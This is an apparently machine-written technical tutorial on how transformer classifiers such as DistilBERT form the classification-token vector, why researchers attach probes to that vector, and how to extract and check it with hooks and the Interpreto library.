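# Probing the Classification Token in Fine-Tuned Transformer Classifiers

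## How a transformer classifier turns an input into one vector and a label

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as a topic to a news story or "spam" to an email. Many classifiers are transformers, a family of neural networks that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every word of its input, but the label applies to the whole input, so the network has to get from many vectors to one. Most of these classifiers use the vector at the classification token, a special token that the software adds to every input. A small final part of the network, the head, computes the label from that vector.

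Researchers use probes to examine what the vector contains. A probe is a small classifier trained on these vectors to predict a property of the input, such as its topic, its word order or the gender of its writer. The network that produced the vectors stays fixed while the probe trains, so the probe can succeed only by using information already in the vectors.

These models are small by present standards but still widely used. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, list document search, classification and the screening of toxic prompts before they reach a large language model as uses. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives response times of 10 to 70 milliseconds for specialized decision models and half a second to five seconds for a large language model, but notes that the gap depends heavily on hardware and model size.

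### From a sentence to rows of numbers

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced the model that made the classification token standard in language processing. Its base version has 12 layers, 110 million parameters and vectors of 768 numbers. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) compressed the model. They kept the vector size but only every second layer, which left six layers and 66 million parameters, and then trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one. DistilBERT was slightly less accurate than BERT on IMDb, a set of film reviews to sort into positive and negative (92.8% against 93.5%).

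The example in this section is a DistilBERT model that receives the sentence "Oil prices fell on Monday as demand slowed." The model was fine-tuned on AG News, a collection of news items in four classes (World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology).

A tokenizer cuts the sentence into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word fragments. It splits rare words into several fragments, but every word here is common enough to be a single token, and the full stop is also a token. The tokenizer then adds the classification token, written [CLS], at the front and a separator token at the end, which brings the total to 11 tokens.

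Next the model looks up 768 learned numbers for each token and another 768 for its position in the sequence, adds the two sets and normalizes the result. The sentence is now a table with 11 rows and 768 columns. At this stage the [CLS] row is the same for every input, because it always has the same token in the same position. Anything in that row that later distinguishes one input from another must come from the other rows.

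### How the classification token gathers information

The table passes through six layers, and each layer replaces every row with a new one. The new row at each position is that position's hidden state after that layer. Information moves between positions only in the self-attention step.

In self-attention the layer multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update [CLS], at position 0, it compares the query of [CLS] with the key of every position j, including its own, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

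αⱼ = softmaxⱼ(q₀ · kⱼ / √64)

The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total to give the weights αⱼ. The new content for [CLS] is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ. If the weights were 0.4 for "oil", 0.3 for "prices" and close to zero for most other positions, [CLS] would receive mainly a blend of the values at those two positions. The dot products are scaled down before the softmax because Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large ones push it into a region where its gradients are too small to train on.

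DistilBERT does this 12 times in parallel in each layer, with different matrices each time and with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers (hence the 64 in the formula). Each parallel copy is called an "attention head" and is unrelated to the classifier's head. The layer joins the 12 results into one vector of 768 numbers, applies another matrix, adds the result to the old hidden state and normalizes the sum. A small two-layer network then processes each position separately, and the layer adds the network's output to the network's input and normalizes again.

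In the first layer, [CLS] can draw only on the vectors of individual tokens. But the other positions also exchange information, so by the second layer the row for "demand" may already contain information from "slowed", and [CLS] can use the combination. After six layers, the hidden state of [CLS] can depend on every word and on how the words relate. The architecture doesn't force it to keep all of this information, and it has only 768 numbers, compared with 11 × 768 in the whole table.

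The software usually processes texts in batches and lengthens the shorter ones with padding tokens. The DistilBERT code sets the attention scores of padding positions to minus infinity. This gives those positions zero weight, so [CLS] collects nothing from them.

### From the vector to class probabilities

The hidden state of [CLS] after the sixth layer is the CLS vector, v. The classifier discards the other ten rows. According to Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_distilbert*, part of the widely used Transformers library that the company Hugging Face maintains, the rest of the computation is short:

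z = W₂ ReLU(W₁v + b₁) + b₂

W₁ is a 768 × 768 matrix, and its layer is called "dense" because every output depends on every input. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W₂ has four rows, one for each news class, and z holds the four class scores. Only during training, the code applies dropout between the two layers, setting a random share of the numbers to zero to discourage overfitting. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives 0.2 as the default share.

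A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In an invented example, the oil sentence scores 0.4 for World, −2.1 for Sports, 3.9 for Business and 0.6 for Science/Technology. The probabilities are about 2.8%, 0.2%, 93.5% and 3.4%, so the label is Business.

The head has about 594,000 parameters, under 1% of the model, so nearly all the processing of the sentence happens before it, in the extractor. We can write the classifier as f(x) = c(h(x)), where the extractor h turns input x into the vector v and the head c turns v into class scores. Some designs have more than one reasonable place to separate h from c.

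### How the designs differ

Most encoder classifiers follow this pattern, but the layers between the vector and the scores vary, and papers do not always describe them completely. Leaving out dropout, the main designs are:

| Model | Where the vector comes from | Steps from the vector to the class scores |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | [CLS], the first token | Dense layer, tanh, linear layer |
| RoBERTa | Start-of-text token, also first | Dense layer, tanh, linear layer |
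| DistilBERT | [CLS] | Dense layer, ReLU, linear layer |
| Vision Transformer, fine-tuned | Class token, placed before the image patches | Linear layer |
| ModernBERT | [CLS] or the average of all tokens | Dense layer, GELU, linear layer |
| Decoder classifiers | Usually the last token | Usually a linear layer |

BERT's released code includes a layer that the formula in its paper omits. Devlin and colleagues write the output as softmax(CWᵀ), where C is the final hidden state of [CLS] and W is the only new matrix in fine-tuning. In the released model, a dense layer called the pooler first multiplies the hidden state by a 768 × 768 matrix and applies the tanh function, which maps each result into the range from −1 to 1. The last linear layer therefore receives a transformed version of the [CLS] hidden state. The documentation of AllenNLP's *bert_pooler* describes the pooler as part of the BERT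 model itself, and a reimplementation in PaddleNLP, another language-processing library, has the same sequence of first token, dense layer and tanh.

*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) introduced a retrained version of BERT. In the Hugging Face code, its classifier loads the model without a pooler and uses a new dense layer with tanh instead. The paper doesn't mention this layer, as a user pointed out in the forum thread *What is the purpose of the additional dense layer in classification heads?* DistilBERT's developers removed the pooler from the architecture altogether. Its classifier has a dense layer in the pooler's place, so the head has the same shape as BERT's, but the initial weights differ. BERT's pooler starts fine-tuning with pre-trained weights, while the dense layers of RoBERTa and DistilBERT start with random ones. A reply in another thread, *Classification Heads in BERT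 and DistilBERT for Sequence Classification*, concludes that BERT and DistilBERT have the same head overall, which is true of the shape but not the weights. DeBERTa, another successor to BERT, also passes the first token through a dense layer, but the user can set the activation function, which defaults to GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU.

Image classifiers adopted the same device. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The model puts one more learned vector in front of the patches, and that vector's final state, after normalization, represents the image. The classification head has a hidden layer during pre-training and is replaced for fine-tuning by a single linear layer whose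 weights all start at zero.

In ModernBERT, which Warner and colleagues built with newer components, there is less reason to treat the first token as representing the whole text. Only every third layer lets each position attend to all others. In the remaining layers, a position attends only to its neighbours within a window of 128 tokens. The oil sentence fits easily into that window, but in a long report [CLS] has no direct access to the later paragraphs in most layers. Hugging Face's classifier has a setting that selects either the classification token ("cls", the default) or the average of the input's token hidden states ("mean"). The contributor warner-benjamin gave the local attention as the reason for offering "mean" and thought that averaging could outperform the classification token.

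Decoder models, the type behind GPT and most chatbots, mask later positions so that each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. A classification token at the front would therefore receive nothing from the text. Only the last token can attend to the whole input, so classifiers built on decoders usually use its hidden state. "Pooled vector" is the general term for the one vector per input on which a classifier bases its label, whether it comes from a classification token, an average or the last token.

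### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Developers first pre-train each of these models on one task with a large body of data, then fine-tune it on another with labelled examples. The effect of pre-training on the classification token varies considerably between models.

BERT had two pre-training tasks. For masked language modelling, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them and trained the network to predict the originals, each from the hidden state at its own position. The second task, next-sentence prediction, used the classification token, [CLS]. The network received two stretches of text, A and B. Half the time B followed A in the source, and half the time it was a random piece of the corpus. The network was trained to predict which from the [CLS] vector, and the final model reached 97% to 98% accuracy. This trained the [CLS] vector to combine information from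 both stretches, but only the information that helps with that one decision. Devlin and colleagues note that the vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning.

Devlin and colleagues found that results got worse without the second task, next-sentence prediction. Liu and colleagues retrained the base model with and without it and found that removing it improved results or made little difference. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 84.0% with the task and 84.7% without it, when each input came from a single document. On SST-2, a sentiment test, accuracy was 92.9% with it and 92.7% without. Liu and colleagues suggest that the earlier comparison may have removed the training signal but kept the paired input format. RoBERTa and ModernBERT were both trained without the task, so their classification tokens have had no training in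 summarizing a text before fine-tuning.

DistilBERT was also trained without next-sentence prediction, but its six layers were initialized with weights from BERT, which had been trained with it. Sanh and colleagues also added a loss term that aligns the direction of DistilBERT's hidden states with BERT's. Some of what BERT's classification token had acquired may therefore have carried over. Sanh and colleagues did not test this, but they found that starting from BERT's weights improved performance overall. With random initial weights, DistilBERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, fell 3.69 points from 77.0.

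The Vision Transformer is at the other extreme because its main pre-training task was classification, on up to 303 million labelled images, with the label predicted from the class token. The token's vector therefore already summarized the image before any fine-tuning. As a quick check, Dosovitskiy and colleagues could freeze the network and fit a linear map from its vectors to new classes, which is effectively a probe.

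To fine-tune the AG News classifier, a developer first attaches the new head to the pre-trained DistilBERT. For each training article, the model computes the four probabilities, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. An optimizer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The standard procedure from the BERT paper adjusts all the weights in the embeddings, the layers and the head. It makes three passes over the data in batches of 32, with a learning rate between 0.00002 and 0.00005. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any result in their paper within an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's machine-learning processors.

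The four scores depend on the article only through the 768 numbers in v, so the training signal reaches the six layers only through those numbers. The loss neither rewards nor directly penalizes keeping information in v that doesn't help tell the four topics apart.

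## Why probes are attached to the vector the head receives

Researchers usually probe a fine-tuned classifier at the vector v that the head receives. Poché does this with a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on AG News in *Classification Concept-based Explanation Tutorial*, written for the software library Interpreto. Poché calls this common practice and adds that other positions make no sense at this layer.

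Four claims support probing v: it is the only input to the head, each input text yields one such vector of fixed length, the training loss acts on it directly, and it takes little memory to store and little compute to compare. Some of these claims also support probing other vectors, and much of the evidence against the classification token comes from models without fine-tuning.

### The head receives nothing else

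Since f(x) = c(h(x)), two articles with the same vector v get the same class scores, however different their wording. Anything about an article that affects its label must therefore affect v.

The classifier discards the final hidden states at other positions, so changing those ten rows for the oil sentence would not change the label. The other tokens last contribute in the sixth layer's self-attention step, when [CLS] attends to the rows that the fifth layer produced, so a probe on the final row for "prices" measures information that the classifier computed too late to use.

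This test alone doesn't single out v, because the whole table after the fifth layer also passes it. Given that table, the input has no further effect on the label. But for the oil sentence the table is 11 times the size of v, and it grows with the length of the text. In BERT, the final [CLS] hidden state and the pooler's output both pass, so a researcher still has to choose between them.

### One vector of fixed length for each input

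A standard probe, such as logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities), needs the same number of input values for every example. The rows of the table don't provide this directly, because texts differ in length. The CLS vector does, and Roitman describes it as a fixed-length representation of the entire input. It suits properties of the whole text, such as its topic or the gender of its writer, because each text has one vector and one label. It is a poor choice for studying properties of a single word, such as whether "fell" is a verb.

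An average of the token hidden states also has a fixed length. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) describes both the average and the [CLS] vector as conventional ways to represent a sentence with BERT. The need for a fixed length is therefore a reason to use a pooled vector instead of separate tokens, but not a reason to prefer the classification token to an average. In a fine-tuned classifier, the choice between them depends on which one the head receives.

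The argument from storage and computing time has the same limit. At four bytes per number, a CLS vector takes about 3 kilobytes, and the vectors of 10,000 articles take about 31 megabytes. Storing the token embeddings and the output of all six layers would take 77 vectors for the oil sentence alone. Using one vector per text also makes comparisons much faster. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, consider a search for the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. If BERT reads each pair together, it must run 49,995,000 times, which takes about 65 hours. With one vector per sentence, it runs 10,000 times in about five seconds, and comparing the vectors takes about a hundredth of a second. Their system uses an average by default, so the saving doesn't depend on the classification token.

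### The training loss acts on it directly

The training signal reaches the layers only through v, so for the final hidden state hⱼ at position j, with [CLS] at position 0,

∂loss/∂hⱼ = 0 for every j other than 0.

A small change to the final row for "prices" doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't directly optimize what that row contains. The row still changes during fine-tuning because each layer applies the same weight matrices at every position, so an update that improves the [CLS] row also alters the others. Rows in earlier layers do receive a training signal through the attention of later layers.

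*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) gives some indirect evidence that the last layer differs from the earlier ones. It tracks the effect of a minimal change to one token through the 12 layers of a fine-tuned BERT model. The effect grew with depth but fell in the last layer. The paper's explanation is that earlier layers keep general-purpose representations, while fine-tuning makes the last one more like a task-specific classifier. The drop is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

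This reason applies only to models that someone has fine-tuned with the classification token as the pooled vector, not to pre-trained BERT or RoBERTa.

### What the argument leaves open

The head's output may not depend on a property that v contains. Consider a linear head with four classes, z = Wv + b. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and four scores have three independent differences, so the head's probabilities depend on at most three directions in the 768-dimensional space. Changing v along the remaining 765 or more directions does not affect the output, but a probe trained on v can use all of them. DistilBERT's head has a ReLU layer, so the directions that have no effect vary from one input to another, but the same count holds for small changes around almost any v. Poché similarly writes of concepts that finding a direction in the vectors means that the model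 has access to it, not that the model uses it.

Conversely, a property can affect the label and then disappear from v. Suppose a sentiment classifier receives four equally common reviews, "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". It has to detect "not" to label them correctly, but its extractor produces only two vectors, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones. Half the reviews in each group contain "not", so a probe for negation on v would be right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although negation helped to determine every label. A researcher would have to look in earlier layers to find it.

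### Averages and untuned classification tokens

The best-known objection to the classification token is that an average often works better. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, compared the two in every layer of pre-trained BERT, without fine-tuning. Their average left out [CLS] itself and the padding. For each of five properties they used 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. The results for [CLS] below come from subtracting the differences they published:

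| Property | Average, layer 12 | [CLS], layer 12 | Largest lead of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.31 (layer 7) |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.19 (layer 3) |
| Tense of the main verb | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.05 (layer 1) |
| Whether the object is singular or plural | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.07 (layer 1) |
| Whether two clauses are swapped | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.05 (layer 4) |

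On the first four properties, the average matched or beat [CLS] in every layer, except that it scored 0.01 lower for tense in layer 6. [CLS] did better in each of the last five layers on the clause task, which uses sentences such as "I cut myself and the glass broke", where the events are in the wrong order.

Mohebbi and colleagues also estimated how much each token contributed to the probes' answers. In the higher layers, information about length was mostly in the separator token and the full stop. A word swap mainly changed the hidden states of the swapped words. An average includes all of these positions, while [CLS] has only what attention has moved into it, which probably explains much of the gap. Location doesn't explain everything, though, because a clause swap mainly changed the hidden states of "and" and "but", and the average still did worse than [CLS] on it in the last layers.

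Probes on the classification token do well on some other properties. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) reports linear probes that sort sentences into four types by how the verb combines with its subject and objects. All probes were near chance (25%) in layer 1. From layer 2 onwards, probes on [CLS], the subject, the verb, the object and the determiner exceeded 90% accuracy, with [CLS] and the verb highest.

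Reimers and Gurevych tested whether BERT gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. They scored sentence pairs by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and compared the resulting ranking with human ratings. Over seven datasets, the rank correlation (multiplied by 100) was 29.19 for untuned [CLS] vectors and 54.81 for averages of BERT's token vectors. Averages of vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one vector regardless of context, reached 61.32.

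That result shows that the CLS vector is a poor ready-made measure of meaning, but it is weaker evidence about probing. When Reimers and Gurevych trained logistic regression on the same kinds of vectors for seven classification tasks, mean accuracy was 84.66% for [CLS], 84.94% for the BERT average and 81.52% for GloVe. They explain that cosine similarity treats all dimensions equally, while logistic regression can weight some more than others. A probe can do the same, so a vector that works poorly for direct comparison can still contain the information a probe uses.

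They also fine-tuned BERT with each type of pooling. Two copies of the network with shared weights turned two sentences into vectors, and a classifier used the vectors to predict whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. Before this training, the correlations on one similarity benchmark were 16.50 for the [CLS] vector and 46.35 for the average. Afterwards they were 79.80 and 80.78. The later figures come from the benchmark's development set rather than its test set, but the gap shrank from about 30 points to about one. This is good evidence that the untuned [CLS] vector is weak because of how it was trained, and that training with a loss that acts on the vector can largely correct the weakness.

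Fine-tuning can also remove differences that a probe finds beforehand. *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports* (2026) uses simple classifiers on raw [CLS] vectors to detect the effect of extra pre-training a Finnish BERT model on medical reports, though it acknowledges that these vectors represent meaning poorly. In a few exploratory runs with full fine-tuning, the effect largely disappeared, and models with and without the extra pre-training performed similarly. Results from an untuned vector therefore don't necessarily hold for a fine-tuned one.

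None of these comparisons makes the average a better target for probing in a classifier whose head receives the CLS vector, v. If a probe recovered a property from the average but not from v, the property would be present in the last layer, but in rows that the head does not use.

### Class information in other image tokens

A stronger objection comes from models trained or fine-tuned for classification. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) studied seven Vision Transformers. In the standard design, the head multiplies the class token's final hidden state by a matrix E with one row per class. Vilas et al. also applied E to the image tokens' hidden states and checked whether the correct class got the highest score.

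In the last layer it did so at 61% of image tokens in a model with patches of 32 × 32 pixels. The highest rate was 90%, in a model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The loss had never acted directly on these final hidden states, so they can carry class information without it. The lowest rate, 52%, was in a model that pools by averaging the image tokens. The loss does reach every final hidden state in that model, but it only requires their average to indicate the class.

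The image tokens didn't copy the class from the class token. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between image tokens in the 32-pixel model, the rate fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. When they blocked attention between the image tokens and the class token, the rate didn't change. Alignment with the correct class increased from layer to layer, so some class information was readable well before the last layer.

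Probing v can show only what reached the head, so it can miss information in the image tokens. The share of images in which the correct class ranked first in at least one image token was higher than the model's accuracy. In some misclassified images, then, the network had information pointing to the right answer that didn't determine the result at the class token. The criterion is lenient, because a 224 × 224 pixel image gives 49 tokens of this size and only one has to meet it, but the share was also well above that of a network with random weights. Someone who wants to know why a classifier failed may need to look at the image tokens.

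Vilas and colleagues also question linear probes. They trained a separate probe for each token position and layer of the 32-pixel model, with ten examples per class. In some inner layers, the probes identified the class more accurately than E did. They then removed image tokens in order of their probe scores and measured the classifier's accuracy. The probe scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered for its decisions. A score based on how much extra attention to a token would strengthen the correct class at the class token did predict this. This is unsurprising, because that score directly estimates a token's influence on the class token, while a probe score only measures how readable the class is. But the result does show that decoding the class from a token is a poor guide to that token's importance.

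Moving the probe to v removes part of this problem, because the head receives any information the probe finds there. But finding the information doesn't show that the head uses it. The matrix E can't replace a probe in general, because applying it to v only gives the classifier's own class scores. E has no row for the writer's gender or any other property outside the task.

### Reading from single tokens and from every layer

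Some properties belong to a small part of the input, and a single vector for the whole input can dilute them. Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SuperActivators* with general pre-trained models, without fine-tuning them for the task. They represented each concept, such as "person" or "sarcasm", as a direction in the vector space and scored every token by its dot product with that direction. Most tokens in the relevant part of an input scored no higher than unrelated tokens, but a few scored much higher. Their method reports a concept as present if the highest-scoring token passes a threshold taken from the top of that concept's score range.

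The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which handles text and images. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Strongest single tokens | Whole-input vector | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (objects in photographs) | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Pascal (objects in photographs) | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
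| Sarcasm (text) | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| iSarcasm (text) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in text) | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The whole-input vector for images is the classification token. The text models have no such token, so Goldberg and colleagues used an average of the token vectors instead, and the text results are not direct evidence about [CLS]. The image results compare single tokens with a classification token, and the gap on COCO is large. A person in the corner of a photograph may occupy only a few patches, and these models were not trained to preserve the person's presence in one vector. For an AG News classifier, the comparison suggests that v could easily miss a passing mention of a company, but is a more natural place to look for the article's topic.

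For models without a classification head, the best place to attach a probe has to be found by experiment. *ReLope* (2026) uses probes on a frozen text-and-image model to predict whether the model's answer will be correct. Of the fixed choices of position and layer it searched, the last token's hidden state at a selected layer worked best. But the model produces that state to generate an answer, and is not explicitly trained to make correctness easy to predict from it. *ReLope* therefore also tests a probe that learns how much weight to give each token.

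Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, extend the search to all tokens and all layers at once. Their probe first combines the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combines the layer vectors into another, and a linear classifier predicts the label from the result. The underlying language models stay frozen. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts labelled for toxicity, they compared three ways of combining the vectors from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

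| Method | Trainable parameters | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pooling (average or maximum) | 3,000 | 73.53 |
| One learned weight per token and per layer | 100,000 | 80.49 |
| Multi-head self-attention | 35 million | 84.51 |

The order was the same on two larger models. Meyoyan and Del Corro attribute the gains mainly to where the probe reads rather than to its added capacity. The seven-point gain from learned weights supports this, since that probe remains small. The last four points are harder to interpret because they come with about 350 times as many parameters, and a probe of that size can do much of the classification itself.

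The experiment also doesn't test the final pooled vector against the alternatives. Even the fixed-pooling baseline combines all the layers, and the frozen model has no head trained for toxicity, so no vector in it corresponds to v. A single well-chosen layer can also be enough. In results that Meyoyan and Del Corro quote from earlier work, SentriLlama, a classifier that cuts the same language model off at one selected layer, reached 95.79% on IMDb and 95.94% on SST-2, compared with 95.15% and 95.39% for their best probe. But on a task with several emotions, their probe reached 87.68% and SentriLlama 82.20%.

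Their learned weights show that useful evidence can be spread over many layers. For toxic prompts that the probe classified correctly, the weight was spread over layers 17 to 28, the last layer. For harmless ones, it was concentrated in layers 27 and 28, with a smaller share on the token embeddings. A developer who wants the most accurate toxicity filter has good reason to use all of this evidence. In the AG News classifier, the same search could find where the topic first becomes readable, but only the part of that information that reaches v can affect the label.

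## Splitting a classifier at its head and extracting the vectors

To probe the AG News classifier f(x) = c(h(x)), a researcher runs the extractor h on a set of articles and stores the vector v it produces for each one. The head c can still be applied to the stored vectors. In *Interpreto*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) also split a classifier into a "feature extractor" and a "predictor" before looking for patterns in its vectors.

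The extraction takes only a few lines of code, but mistakes are hard to notice. A vector from the wrong layer or token also has 768 numbers, and a probe trained on it will still produce an accuracy score.

### The arrays at each step

Poché takes 1,000 articles from the AG News training set and cuts the fine-tuned DistilBERT after its sixth layer. The tokenizer turns each batch of n articles into an n × l array of token numbers, where l is the length of the longest article in the batch. It also produces a mask of the same shape that marks the padding. If a batch consists of the 11-token oil sentence and a 40-token article, both arrays are 2 × 40, and the last 29 entries in the oil sentence's row are padding.

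The sixth layer returns an array of 2 × 40 × 768. The researcher keeps position 0 of each text, where [CLS] is, which leaves 2 × 768, and adds these rows to the ones from earlier batches. At the end there are four arrays with their rows in the same order:

| Array | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A, the activation matrix | 1,000 × 768 | Row i is h(xᵢ), the vector of article i |
| Z | 1,000 × 4 | The full model's class scores |
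| Predictions | 1,000 | The class with the highest score |
| True labels | 1,000 | The class given in the dataset |

A study of the model's behaviour needs the predicted labels, which differ from the true labels wherever the model makes a mistake. Poché, for example, groups the articles by predicted class before searching for patterns within a class. A record of which articles the model saw during fine-tuning is also useful, because their vectors may separate the topics more cleanly than those of new articles.

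These models run in PyTorch, which controls dropout and gradients separately. Calling model.eval() turns dropout off. Running the model inside torch.no_grad() saves memory by discarding the intermediate results needed to compute gradients, but it doesn't change whether dropout is on. DistilBERT applies dropout to the embeddings, to the attention weights and inside every layer, so with dropout on, the same article gives a different v on each run. Hugging Face's loading function turns dropout off, but a model that has just been trained may still have it on.

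### Cutting before or after the dense layer

"Just before the head" can mean more than one place. In the DistilBERT code by Hugging Face (2019), the variable pooled_output holds, in turn, the hidden state of [CLS], the dense layer's output, that output after ReLU, and the result after dropout. With dropout off, the last two are equal. The two common cuts store either v, the hidden state after the sixth layer, or u = ReLU(W₁v + b₁), which leaves only z = W₂u + b₂ to compute. BERT can similarly be cut before the pooler or after its tanh.

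| Cut | Stored values | What remains of the head |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, after the sixth layer (v) | Positive and negative | Dense layer, ReLU, linear layer |
| DistilBERT, after the ReLU (u) | Zero or positive, with no upper limit | Linear layer |
| BERT, after the last layer | Positive and negative | Dense layer, tanh, linear layer |
| BERT, after the tanh | Between −1 and 1 | Linear layer |

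The signs of the entries matter because some methods accept only non-negative values. One is non-negative matrix factorization, which explains each vector as a sum of parts with no subtraction, so it works on u but not v. The entries of v have both signs because each DistilBERT layer ends by normalizing the 768 numbers to a mean of zero, then applying a learned scale and shift.

We can make much stronger claims about a vector when the rest of the head after it is linear, as it is for u. Entry i of u adds exactly W₂[k, i] · uᵢ to the score of class k, and the score is the sum of these contributions and the constant b₂[k]. A change δ in u therefore changes the scores by W₂δ for every article. The effect of a change in v depends on which of the 768 ReLU units are active for the article, so a measurement on one article may not hold for another.

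Cutting after the ReLU also loses information. Wherever the dense layer's output is negative, u contains a zero, so two articles with different v can have the same u. BERT's pooler uses tanh, which maps different inputs to different outputs, so it loses nothing in exact arithmetic if its square matrix is invertible, as a trained one almost always is. In practice, tanh squeezes large values together near −1 and 1. A linear probe can therefore give different results before and after the pooler, so a researcher should always state where the vectors were taken.

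The ReLU in DistilBERT's head is not a named module, so cutting at the `pre_classifier` module gives the dense layer's output before the ReLU. To get u, a researcher can instead store the input of the `classifier` module. If an array that should contain u has negative numbers, the cut was in the wrong place.

### Tools for getting the vectors out

The simplest tool is the Transformers library. With the option output_hidden_states=True, it returns the hidden states of every layer along with the class scores. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the list of hidden states starts with the output of the embeddings, so DistilBERT returns seven arrays, numbered 0 to 6. The sixth layer's output is entry 6, although the model's own list of layers, which also starts at 0, numbers that layer 5. A researcher who takes entry 5 of the returned list therefore gets the output of the fifth layer.

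Documentation can make this worse by numbering layers inconsistently. Poché describes split_points=5 as a cut at the sixth layer, but Interpreto's *ModelWithSplitPoints* reference page describes split_points=10 as the 10th layer of GPT-2. Under Poché's numbering, it would be the eleventh.

Even the final entry of the returned list is not always what the head receives, because some models normalize or otherwise process the last layer's output first. Hugging Face warns that the final entry and `last_hidden_state` can therefore differ. In the forum thread *Swin transformer hidden states( feature map) different*, a user tested the two for equality on an image model and got "False". In DistilBERT they are equal because the code returns the sixth layer's output unchanged.

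This option also uses a lot of memory. With Poché's batch size of 1,024, if one article in the batch has 512 tokens, each array takes 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and all seven take 11.3 gigabytes. The vectors at position 0 of the last layer take 3.1 megabytes. George, a user on the Hugging Face forum, ran out of memory this way with a BERT classifier and asked how to get only the last hidden state. For DistilBERT, one solution is to call `model.distilbert`, the model without its head, which returns only the last layer by default.

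Older versions of the library also carry a risk when several threads use the same model. They collected hidden states by temporarily replacing the layers' functions on every call, so the threads could interfere with each other. In *Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*, Cyrilvallez (2026) reported that the outputs collected in a two-thread test were "fully random" before the fix. The fix, which uses forward hooks, entered the main code in February 2026, but the maintainers had not added it to version 4 at that time.

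A forward hook is a user-written function that PyTorch runs whenever a chosen module finishes, with access to the module's input and output. A hook on pre_classifier in DistilBERT can store that module's input, which is v, with shape n × 768. Researchers don't need to specify a layer number or token position, because the model's code has already selected [CLS]. In RoBERTa, the head receives the whole table and selects the first token internally, so the hook must go on the dense layer inside the head.

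Hooks depend on the exact modules they are attached to. The library attaches its own hooks to layers of a particular class, and Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* warns that these hooks never run if someone swaps in a different class without updating the reference. The usual loading function makes that update automatically, but a model built by hand needs a separate call.

NNsight is a library that handles the hooks for the user. The user runs the model inside a block of code called a trace and names the modules whose outputs to keep. Interpreto's ModelWithSplitPoints builds on it and adds batching, tokenization and a choice of positions. The user gives the cut as a layer number or a module path, or gives several cuts at once. The main settings for positions are:

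| Setting | Vectors it returns |
|---|---|
| CLS_TOKEN | The first position of each text |
| ALL_TOKENS | Every position, including special tokens and padding |
| TOKEN | Every token except special tokens (nine for the oil sentence) |
| WORD or SENTENCE | One combined vector per word or sentence, without special tokens |
| SAMPLE | One combined vector per text, without special tokens |

The last two rows use an average by default, but the user can choose a sum or a maximum. Poché and colleagues recommend CLS_TOKEN for classification. SAMPLE only approximately matches a ModernBERT classifier with the "mean" setting, because ModernBERT's average includes the special tokens and SAMPLE leaves them out.

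For a single DistilBERT model, a hook on pre_classifier is the most direct method. Interpreto saves more work when the researcher also wants to search the vectors for patterns, since it covers the later steps too. Poché and colleagues list probes as a planned addition, so for now they have to be trained with other software. A hook is also safer for extracting u, because Interpreto's extraction code is written for an n × l × 768 array at the cut, and the modules inside DistilBERT's head produce n × 768.

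### Feeding the stored vectors back through the head

If the extraction worked, c(A) equals Z: the head turns the stored vectors into the same class scores as the full model. For DistilBERT the test is:

```python
model.eval()
with torch.no_grad():
    u = torch.relu(model.pre_classifier(A))   # 1,000 × 768
    Z_new = model.classifier(u)               # 1,000 × 4
print((Z_new - Z).abs().max())
```

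The largest difference should be around 0.00001 for numbers stored at full precision. Small differences are normal because changes in batch size or padding can affect rounding. Vectors stored in 16 bits keep only about three significant digits, so they need a looser limit.

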